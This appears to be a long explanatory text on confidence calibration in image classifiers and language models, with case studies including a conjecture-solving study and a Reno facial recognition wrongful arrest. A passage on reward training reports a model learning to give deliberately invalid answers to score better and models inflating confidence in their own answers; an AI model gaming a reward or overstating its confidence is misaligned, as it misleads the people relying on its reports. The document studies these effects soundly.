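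The standard correction for overconfidence comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). After training and freezing the network, an engineer collects labelled images it hasn't seen. She divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. She tries different values of T and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty on these images. The penalty for each image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. Like the Brier score, this penalty is a proper scoring rule.

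Suppose the smoke camera's network gives the same logits (5, 2 and 1) to 100 of these images, of which 74 show fire, 16 show steam and 10 show neither.

| Temperature | Fire | Steam | Neither | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 94% | 5% | 2% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 74% | 16% | 10% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 61% | 23% | 16% | 0.78 |

A temperature of 2 gives the lowest penalty of the three, and its probabilities match the observed frequencies. A temperature below 1 would raise confidence, which helps if a network is underconfident. Fire remains the top prediction at every temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't affect accuracy.

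Temperature scaling is a post-hoc method, one that adjusts a finished model. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of post-hoc methods, explains that they work on any classifier because they need only its predictions. As a result, a sharp picture and a foggy one with the same logits get the same corrected confidence, even if foggy pictures with those logits show fire less often. Temperature scaling doesn't fix the problem with extreme inputs either, because at a temperature of 2, the factor in the earlier example only has to double to produce the same confidence.

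### Overconfident networks and damaged pictures

Guo and colleagues tested networks on six sets of images and several collections of documents. Most of the networks had an ECE between 4% and 10% before correction, and some were worse. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5%, because its confidence was well above its accuracy. Temperature scaling, fitted on 5,000 images, reduced this to 1.3% on 10,000 others. A much smaller network of an older design had an ECE of 4.9% on the same task, although it was less accurate.

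They suggest that training rewards confidence even after it has stopped correcting mistakes. Training minimises the same logarithmic penalty. A large network can eventually classify almost all of its training images correctly, but it can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident about them. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 94% to 99.9%, for example, cuts the penalty from 0.06 to 0.001. The network then has the same high confidence on new images, where it is wrong more often. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty rose, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated. The researchers found that deeper and wider networks were more miscalibrated, but they didn't claim to have proved the cause.

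These good results after correction all assume that the new images come from the same source as the ones used to fit the temperature. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when they don't. They used test images from CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in a thousand categories. They damaged the images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities, which gave 80 damaged versions of each test set. The table gives the ECE across the damaged versions. A quarter of them had an ECE above the upper quartile.

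| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on these pictures, but large errors remained when the damage was severe. The most reliable method was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting settings. Five networks provided most of the benefit. When the networks assign a picture to different categories, the ensemble's confidence is lower than the average of their individual confidence scores.

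The researchers scrambled some of the inputs to a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, and temperature scaling did worse than no correction. The median ECE was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without it. In another test, they gave classifiers that could recognise ten kinds of bacteria a mixture of those ten and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of 90% or more were right. The classifiers had no correct category for the 60 unfamiliar kinds, so every answer about them was wrong, but a useful confidence score would have been low in those cases.

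### Newer networks and more realistic shifts

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established networks with three newer ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was right on 86.2% of ordinary images and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, had found that accuracy and calibration were improving together. Temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration on familiar images, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

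Hekler and colleagues then damaged the images in 19 ways, at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, calibration got worse for the older networks, as in the earlier studies, but improved for the newer ones. This is probably because the newer networks started out underconfident, and damage lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, which brings the two closer together.

Correcting such a network's confidence on ordinary images can make it overconfident on damaged ones. Suppose it is right on 86% of ordinary images with an average confidence of 77%. In fog, its accuracy falls to 65% and its confidence to 66%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. If an engineer had first raised its confidence on ordinary images to 86%, its confidence in fog might be 75%, which is 10 points too high. Temperature scaling had a similar effect on EVA, another of the newer networks, increasing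 its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of damage.

The newer networks' advantage under shift didn't carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues adapted some of the same networks to medical images and tested them on a set of damaged skin photographs, calibration got worse as the error rate rose, even in the newer designs. They suggest that the networks were robust on ImageNet because they had trained on vast numbers of similar images, not because of their design. They didn't test this by comparing networks trained with and without those images, so the cause remains uncertain.

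Artificial fog is only a rough substitute for a new scanner or a new group of patients. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, eye images from different places and wildlife photographs from new locations. Classifiers adapted from foundation models, large networks already trained on huge image collections, were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. Combining three models in an ensemble also improved calibration.

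For single models, the most effective technique was to add irrelevant pictures to the images used for calibration. These were photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the real calibration images, even when the task was to read mammograms. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shift, but the textures often made ensembles worse under shift. The textures probably work by lowering the fitted confidence, which would explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. A hospital therefore can't choose the best correction without some idea of how unfamiliar its future images will be.

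Networks that are well calibrated on clear images can be poorly calibrated on cloudy ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained on satellite or aerial images with networks trained on ordinary photographs. On two of the datasets, the average ECE was almost the same for clear images, at 0.023 and 0.024. Under simulated heavy cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the networks trained on satellite or aerial images and to 0.25 for the others. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles counteracted the effect of the cloud. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) also found that ensembles don't reliably correct miscalibration on damaged images of street scenes, though they still seem to be a sensible default.

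### When calibration survives a shift

A shift in the data doesn't always damage calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, ICML 2026) gives an exact condition for whether covariate shift does. In covariate shift, the mix of images, P(x), changes, but the relation between an image and its label, P(y | x), stays the same. Fog on the lens is an example, as long as the picture still shows what is there.

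For fires, the condition states that a score s is as accurate on the new images as it was on the old ones exactly when

average of P(fire | x) over old images with score s = average of P(fire | x) over new images with score s

A detector's calibration stays the same on new images, even ones that look completely different from the old ones, provided that images with the same score have the same average chance of showing a fire in both sets. Any existing error in the scores also stays the same. In an example from Dong and colleagues, every input with a score of 75% has a true chance of 50%, so the score remains 25 percentage points too high however the mix of those inputs changes.

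The smoke alerts from kitchens and warehouses show how the condition can fail. After recalibration, the software gave both groups a score of 0.8, although about 67% of the kitchen alerts and 93% of the warehouse alerts were fires. Suppose the pictures show which room they come from, but the network doesn't use that information. If the company moves its cameras so that 80% of these alerts come from kitchens, the share of fires drops to 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.93, or about 72%. The chance of fire for any particular picture hasn't changed, but the score is now about 8 percentage points too high.

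Dong and colleagues use their condition to train networks with labelled old images and unlabelled new ones. In one test, the old images were handwritten digits and the new ones were photographs of house numbers. The method reduced a small network's ECE from 61.9% to 21.5%, while calibrating with labels for the new photographs would have reduced it to about 1%. An older approach, importance weighting, gives more weight to old images that resemble the new ones. It also assumes that the relation between image and label is unchanged, and the old images must cover everything that appears in the new ones, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes.

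Missing context can break the assumption that this relation is unchanged. Suppose the camera sees only a close-up of grey vapour, which looks the same in both rooms. The chance of fire for such a picture is then an average over the rooms, and moving the cameras gives kitchens more weight. That chance drops from 80% to about 72%, even though kettles and fires behave as before. Unlabelled pictures can't reveal the change, because the new ones look like the old ones. Someone has to check which alerts were real, or know that the cameras have moved. The asthma patients are a more extreme case, because sending them home would have raised their risk of death while all 46 recorded findings stayed the same.

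### The robot that labelled almost nothing

A low ECE on new data can also be misleading. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) tested two vision models for search-and-rescue robots, first on computer-generated pictures of a disaster arena and then on photographs of the real arena.

One model labels the pixels of a picture as grass, wood, concrete and so on, but leaves a pixel unlabelled when its confidence is below a threshold. Unlabelled pixels don't count towards its ECE or accuracy. Its ECE was 0.448 on the simulated pictures and 0.035 on the real ones, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 98.5%, but the share of pixels it labelled fell from 6% to 1%. The pixels it labelled in the real pictures were easy ones, on which it was almost always right and almost completely confident. The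 better ECE and accuracy therefore don't show that the robot worked better in the real arena than in the simulation.

Temperature scaling made this model's calibration much worse on the photographs. The researchers fitted a temperature of about 19 on simulated pictures, where the model was badly overconfident. On the photographs, this reduced average confidence to roughly 34% for pixels the model classified correctly 98.5% of the time, and ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.642. The same method worked well on the other model, which has to choose a type of ground for every patch it receives. That model's ECE was 0.385 in simulation and 0.403 on the photographs, and temperature scaling cut its ECE on the photographs to 0.067.

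The study covers a single arena, with 52 simulated and 72 real test pictures, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the problem with the denominator is general. A smoke detector that raised one alert a year, always correctly and with 99% confidence, would have an ECE of 0.01 no matter how many fires it missed. Readers of a good calibration figure should therefore check what share of all inputs it covers, and whether the earlier test it is compared with covered the same share. They should also check that the test data resemble what the system will face in use, since a temperature that works in simulation may fail outside it.

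### Alternatives to a single answer

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person, which works if most of its mistakes have low confidence. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, the satellite classifiers of Lehmann and colleagues were right only 15% of the time on average but remained confident enough to answer nearly every case, so an abstention rule would have sent very few of their mistakes to a person. The rescue robot, by contrast, answered so rarely that somebody else would have had to interpret almost the whole scene.

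A classifier can also give a set of possible answers. In conformal prediction, an engineer uses labelled images to find a probability cut-off that the correct category usually meets. Suppose that in 90% of a large calibration set, the correct category had a probability of at least 12%. For each new image, the system lists every category with a probability of 12% or more. If the probabilities are 74% for fire, 16% for steam and 10% for neither, the answer is "fire or steam". These sets contain the correct category about 90% of the time if the new images come from the same source as the calibration images, but this guarantee can fail altogether under shift. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so the rate can be lower for kitchens and higher for warehouses.

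A set can also contain the correct answer but be too large to be useful. The robot's ground classifier put nearly all of its probability on one answer, whether right or wrong, so the standard method couldn't separate plausible alternatives from implausible ones and listed all five possible answers every time, on both simulated and real pictures. An adaptive version, which makes its sets larger or smaller depending on its recent mistakes, did better. With a target of 90%, its sets contained the correct answer 90.7% of the time and had 3.5 answers on average. But this version needs to be given the correct answer after each prediction, which a robot in a collapsed building would rarely have.

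Finally, a system can warn that an input looks unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues argue that such a warning can't rely on the network's final scores, because these can show near certainty even for the strangest inputs. They instead trained networks to have low confidence on images of random noise, which also lowered confidence on pictures from unrelated tasks. A follow-up, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra category that becomes the network's prediction for inputs far from the training data.

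These methods can help with a fogged lens or an unknown species, because the input itself is unusual, but they can't warn about a fact that the input doesn't show. Vapour from a kettle outside the picture may look like the smoke in thousands of training images, and an asthma patient's record was not unusual among the data used to train the pneumonia models.

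## Language models asked how sure they are

If asked, a language model such as ChatGPT can add a percentage for how likely its answer is to be right. It writes this percentage as text, like the answer, and the number is different from the probabilities the model computes internally. It can be far too high. In a November 2026 study, a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, and it solved nine of the problems.

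### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, as an image classifier does with its categories. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives a probability of 70% to "B" (Canberra), 25% to "A" (Sydney) and 5% to "C" (Melbourne). The 70% is a token probability. If the user then asks how sure the model is, it might write "95%". This stated confidence comes from a new prediction about how the conversation should continue, and it need not match the 70%.

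Token probabilities are harder to use for longer answers. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of one exact wording, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability of the same correct answer. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) avoids this by asking the model whether its answer is correct and dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which affects models that reason in writing. Once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", it is very likely to give "C" as its final answer, even if the reasoning was poor. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so users often have only the confidence number the model states.

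The confidence a language model states is only loosely related to its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. The correlation across individual answers averaged 0.135, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

A language model's stated confidence may partly reflect how committed it is to an answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and either submitted it to an imaginary user or replied "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right,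 with a median difference in AUROC of 0.20. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well, and they ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

This result could have a simpler explanation. If a model submits every answer above some confidence level, its confidence will predict the choice very well even if that confidence reflects only the chance of being right. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remaining part still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness.

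Michael and colleagues, by contrast, found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in the three models where they could compare the two. The findings are compatible because Kumaran measured discrimination, while Michael and colleagues measured calibration. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) also shows that which measure looks better can depend on the method of comparison, even for the same answers.

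### How training affects confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Training minimises the same logarithmic penalty used for image classifiers, so the model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Xie and colleagues argue that this naturally favours calibration.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after this training on a standard knowledge test. All six became more accurate but worse calibrated. The ECE of their token probabilities rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in one of the least affected models and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the most affected. The percentages the models stated also became worse calibrated in all six.

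The same researchers showed each model an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. On average, models gave a percentage 18 points higher when the researchers presented the answer as the model's own than when they presented the same answer as the user's. The evidence for the answer was the same in both cases, so at least one of the two percentages had to be wrong.

Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they produce answers and a program rewards the right ones. This can push token probabilities towards 100%. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for 30%. If it picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always picks A, it is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore favours giving A a probability of 100%, even though A is right only 70% of the time.

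Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of this argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* and report the effect in a training run, where average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and overconfidence increased. Xie and colleagues make a similar argument, but when they gave a model an extra round of reward training, its ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135, which they attribute to its higher accuracy. The model had already had reward training, so this experiment doesn't show how the original training affected calibration. Training it on examples of correct answers instead reduced the ECE to 0.034.

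Developers can also reward the stated confidence itself. One method, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes, asks the model for an answer and a confidence c. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (c − z)²

The second part is the Brier penalty. A model with a chance p of being right scores p − p(1 − p), or p², on average if it states p as its confidence, so its score still rises when it is right more often. If developers used only the Brier penalty, the model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns about this kind of incentive.

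Even a proper scoring rule can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one. In a toy task, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) replaced the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one. Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The model learned to give an invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy and ECE were both 0.00. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

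Stated confidence can also stay within a narrow range during such training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined three models that gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. A model learns from the numbers it tries, so one that almost never states 0.3 gets little chance to learn when 0.3 would be right. After calibration training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The training reduced its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. Wang and colleagues got better results by first training models on examples with confidence values across the whole scale.

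### The study of 100 conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model had to consider each one at least 50% likely to be within its reach. Half were to be relatively unknown and half somewhat better known. The model then stated its chance of proving or disproving each conjecture. By 1 September 2026, the same family of models had attempted all 100. The researchers had the solutions written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

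An audit removed 13 conjectures. Eight were already solved when the model gave its scores, two of them by the model itself while it was preparing the list. Three weren't clear true-or-false statements. The model had found counterexamples to the other two, but they worked only because the wording left out a condition. One counterexample set a constant to zero, which made the equation in the conjecture hold automatically.

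The model solved 9 of the remaining 87.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model's mean stated chance of success was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the observed rate was 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, which is the gap between the two averages because the model was overconfident in every row. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% every time. Including all 100 conjectures, of which 13 would then count as solved, barely changes these results.

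The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714, so the solved problems tended to have higher scores than the unsolved ones. Subtracting 50 points from every score would remove most of the overconfidence without changing their order. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems could use that order to choose them. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, whereas 17 chosen at random would include about 1.8 solved problems on average.

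The evidence for the ranking is much weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. Some of the problems are closely related, and the nine solutions come from only six groups. When the researchers allowed for this by resampling whole groups, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from random scores. They also didn't establish that the model put equal effort into every problem. If it worked harder on those it rated highly, that could explain part of the ranking.

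The way the model chose the problems probably explains some of the overconfidence. No score could be below 50%, so with 10% of the problems solved, the ECE had to be at least 0.40. Choosing problems for their high scores also tends to select ones that the model overrated.

But the model also gave high scores to problems where it had only a promising start. For example, it rated one conjecture at 85% and reduced it to two simpler conditions, but it couldn't prove them.

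### What recalibration could fix

Replacing every score with the overall success rate of 10.3% would have lowered the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.093. Replacing each score with the share solved in its row of the table would have lowered it to 0.083. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from lowering the scores in general, and only 0.010 comes from the differences between the rows.

Even that 0.010 is optimistic, because the corrected scores come from the same results used to test them. If the stated chance had nothing to do with success, random differences between the five rows would still produce an apparent gain of about 0.004. Fitting such small groups is also risky. In the last row, a single problem would turn a 90% chance into 0%.

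Recalibration can't show which three of the eight problems in the 80–89% row the model will solve. It also can't be relied on for other fields, or for problems that a mathematician brings to the model, because all the data come from problems the model picked. The model gave no scores of 30%, so recalibration can't show what such a score would mean.

### ConfidenceBench and the human tester

Some models did much better on ConfidenceBench, a July 2026 test described in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions are divided equally between spatial reasoning, precise calculation, word-for-word recall of well-known texts, and facts the model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers tested 15 models three times each and one human volunteer once. The volunteer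 had internet access and one minute per question.

| | Share right | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The two best models had slightly lower Brier scores than the volunteer, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. The volunteer had the lowest ECE. Because the study tested only one person, it can't show whether models are generally better or worse calibrated than people.

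Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale, and its answers were right more often at higher confidence. Its scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score was better than the 0.182 it would have got by giving its accuracy, 76%, as its confidence in every answer. Flash-Lite mostly gave a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.247 it would have got by always giving its accuracy.

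Five models scored worse than the study's baseline of 0.1875, which is the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. This baseline is misleading for the reason Hoessly gave about Brier scores and base rates. A random guesser is wrong three times out of four, which makes its results easier to predict than those of a model right about two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, slightly worse than the baseline, but it would have scored 0.220 if it had stated its overall accuracy of 67% for every answer, so its confidence was still informative.

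### Guessing an author's age

Stated confidence was nearly useless in Lee's October 2026 study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Six models had to match each answer to its author's age and gender and state their confidence. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and several models usually attributed it to one of the adults.

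The correlation column pools four versions of the task, while the others show the version without any background information.

| Model | Average confidence | Share right | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | −0.27 |
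| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | +0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5 had a detectable positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was weak. Two models showed no detectable relationship, and three tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A person who checked only the low-confidence answers from those three would be reviewing the answers more likely to be right.

The study contains thousands of responses but only three texts, chosen to be difficult because their style didn't match their writers' ages. If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer with slightly higher confidence than its right answers, that alone produces a negative correlation. The result shows that stated confidence can fail badly, but not how often it does. Lee didn't test people on the task, and they might also have found it hard.

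### Why the results differ

The models explain only part of the differences. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on ConfidenceBench, but when guessing ages, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Two closely related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in opposite ways. When guessing ages, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy, but its scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On the conjectures, Sol Ultra's scores were far too high but seemed to rank the problems usefully.

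The difficulty of the task explains part of this. Michael and colleagues tested 11 older models, which were right 79% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed how long a person of a given sex and minimum age would live. They gave themselves a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when it was 92%. Their confidence rose as the margin widened, but not by enough. Open conjectures are about as hard as a task can be, so great overconfidence about them fits the pattern.

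Familiarity probably matters too. Calculations and questions about unknowable facts are recognisable types, and a model can earn a good Brier score on a mixed test partly by giving high confidence to the calculations and 25% to the unknowable facts. A new conjecture is harder to judge because a promising method may fail at the last step. In the age study, the texts didn't contain the writers' ages, and the usual link between formal writing and age was misleading. A model that lacks this context and relies on the usual link has no reason to lower its confidence.

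A model's confidence also has to vary between answers to separate the right ones from the wrong ones. DeepSeek V4's confidence in the age study had a standard deviation of only 5 points around an average of 88%, which limited how well it could distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues also found that stated confidence carries little information about individual answers when it clusters in a narrow range. But variation isn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence varied more than twice as much as DeepSeek's and was no better at identifying right answers.

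### A "95%" with no track record

A high confidence figure means little by itself, as Michael and colleagues' tests of Claude Sonnet 4 show. The model's average confidence was 92% on both science questions and true-or-false trivia, but it was right 97% of the time on the science questions and 84% of the time on the trivia. In another test, the researchers showed it answers as if they were its own and asked how likely they were to be correct. Its average confidence was 96%, but only 52% of the answers were correct.

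A user who sees "95%" on an unfamiliar kind of task would therefore do better to start from how often the model, or a similar one, succeeds on tasks of that kind than from odds of 19 to 1. That rate could be more than 95% for a routine science question, but it might be about 10% for an open conjecture in geometric analysis. It is perhaps a third if the model rates the conjecture at 80% or higher, since Sol Ultra solved three of the nine problems it rated that highly. If nobody knows the success rate, the stated number can't replace it.

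It also helps to compare the model's stated confidence across questions. If it gives 95% for nearly everything, including questions it has no way of answering, the number is almost useless for judging any particular answer. If its confidence varies, the user can check the less confident answers first, but should also check some of the confident ones in case the ranking is wrong.

A short track record can be informative. Suppose a user checks 14 answers that the model gave with 95% confidence, all on the same kind of task, and all 14 are right. A model that is right 95% of the time would get all 14 right in about 49% of such checks, while one that is right 80% of the time would do so in only about 4%. The result therefore favours 95% over 80% by about 11 to 1, but it would be much weaker evidence if the 14 questions were closely related, as some of the conjectures were.

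## Facial recognition: a "100 percent match" with the wrong man

Early on 17 September 2023, a police officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested a truck driver named Jason Killinger for trespassing in a casino. The casino's facial recognition software had matched him to a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a valid driver's licence in his own name, and the officer said more than once that he might have the wrong man. A fingerprint check later that day showed that Killinger was not the banned man.

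### The arrest at the Peppermill

Most of the details come from the *Complaint* (2025) that Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper, filed to open Killinger's lawsuit. They are allegations, but the complaint quotes the recording from the body camera of the officer, Richard Jager, with time stamps.

The Peppermill casino had banned a man in March 2023 for sleeping on the premises. Killinger, who estimates that he had gambled there hundreds of times, was getting ready to leave at about 3 a.m. when a guard called him "Mike" and asked for identification. The guard read his licence, apologised and backed off. This was a corrective override, but moments later guards surrounded Killinger, handcuffed him and took him to the security office.

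When Jager arrived, the guards told him about the match. He repeatedly called it a 100% match, and Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes the same figure from the footage. CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino's AI identification software now suing officer after* gives 99.9%, citing a local news site, so somebody may have rounded the number. The software's supplier had not been publicly identified, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, so it isn't clear what the percentage measured.

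Killinger had his licence, a debit card and the casino's player's card in his pocket. His registration, insurance card, pay stub, medical card and union card were in his car. All of them had the same name. The licence was a "Real ID", which the state issues only to people who bring proof of identity in person. Jager had the police check it, and it was valid. The banned man's licence was also valid, and neither man had been arrested before. The complaint says Jager declined to look at the other documents and didn't check the casino's records of Killinger's visits.

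If the match was correct, both licences belonged to one man, and he could not have obtained both honestly. Jager doubted the licences. He told his supervisor that the casino's software was "pretty cool" and that Killinger might have a contact at the motor vehicle department who had supplied a second licence. The supervisor thought they would have to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Jager also compared the photographs himself, and told Killinger that the computer "makes the same determinations that my feeble human brain does". At the jail, however, Jager said he partly believed Killinger.

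The jail booked Killinger as "John Doe". His fingerprints identified him while he was still there, and he left at about 4:10 p.m. after roughly eleven hours in custody. The city then prosecuted him under his real name, although the casino had never banned anyone called Killinger. A judge dismissed the case that November but gave the city a year to reopen it.

### How a face becomes a score

Face matching software uses a neural network, as the image classifiers described earlier do. The network turns each picture into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, rather than choosing a category. Developers train it on many photographs of known people so that two pictures of the same person get similar vectors and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones.

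The software then calculates how similar two vectors are. A common measure is cosine similarity. If every vector has a length of 1, the software multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Suppose, to keep it short, that each vector has only three numbers:

- the face on the casino's camera: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- a banned man's photograph: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- another banned man's photograph: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

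The camera image scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 against the first photograph and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 against the second. If the casino sets a threshold of 0.9, the software reports a match with the first man. A higher threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more real ones, for example when a banned man has grown a beard.

In a one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone, the software compares a face with a single stored picture. In a search, it compares the face with a whole gallery and ranks the results. Some face is always the nearest, so an investigator who asks for the ten best candidates will get ten even if the right person isn't in the gallery. A score threshold allows the software to return nobody, but a larger gallery contains more lookalikes, so the highest score for a wrong person tends to rise as the gallery grows.

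A score of 0.96 means that two pictures are very similar by the network's measure. Even when written as 96%, it is not the probability that they show the same person. Calculating that probability with Bayes' rule requires the odds before the comparison and a likelihood ratio for the score.

Suppose two pictures of the same person are a million times as likely to reach a score of 0.96 as pictures of two different people. At a passport gate, where nearly all travellers carry their own passport, a score of 0.96 makes a true match practically certain. In a search of 10 million faces, each face starts with odds of about 1 to 10 million, even if the right person is certainly among them. The same score raises those odds to about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance.

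No face comparison can justify a probability of exactly 100%, because the odds would then be infinite and no licence, fingerprint or alibi could lower them.

### The base rate in a large search

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly reports as matches. Even a tiny rate can produce many false matches, because one search compares a photo with every face in the gallery. If the gallery has N faces and the false match rate is f, the search returns about N × f wrong people.

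The table assumes a gallery of 10 million faces and software that always finds the right person if he is in it. The last two columns show the share of reported matches that would be correct over many searches.

| False match rate | Wrong people per search | Correct matches if the right person is in the gallery in half of searches | Correct matches if he is there in 5% of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
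| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 33% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 83% | 33% |

Even at the strictest setting, two out of three matches are wrong if the person being sought is rarely in the gallery. Police often can't know whether he is in it. A stranger from another state may have no picture in the system, and then every match is false, however good the software is.

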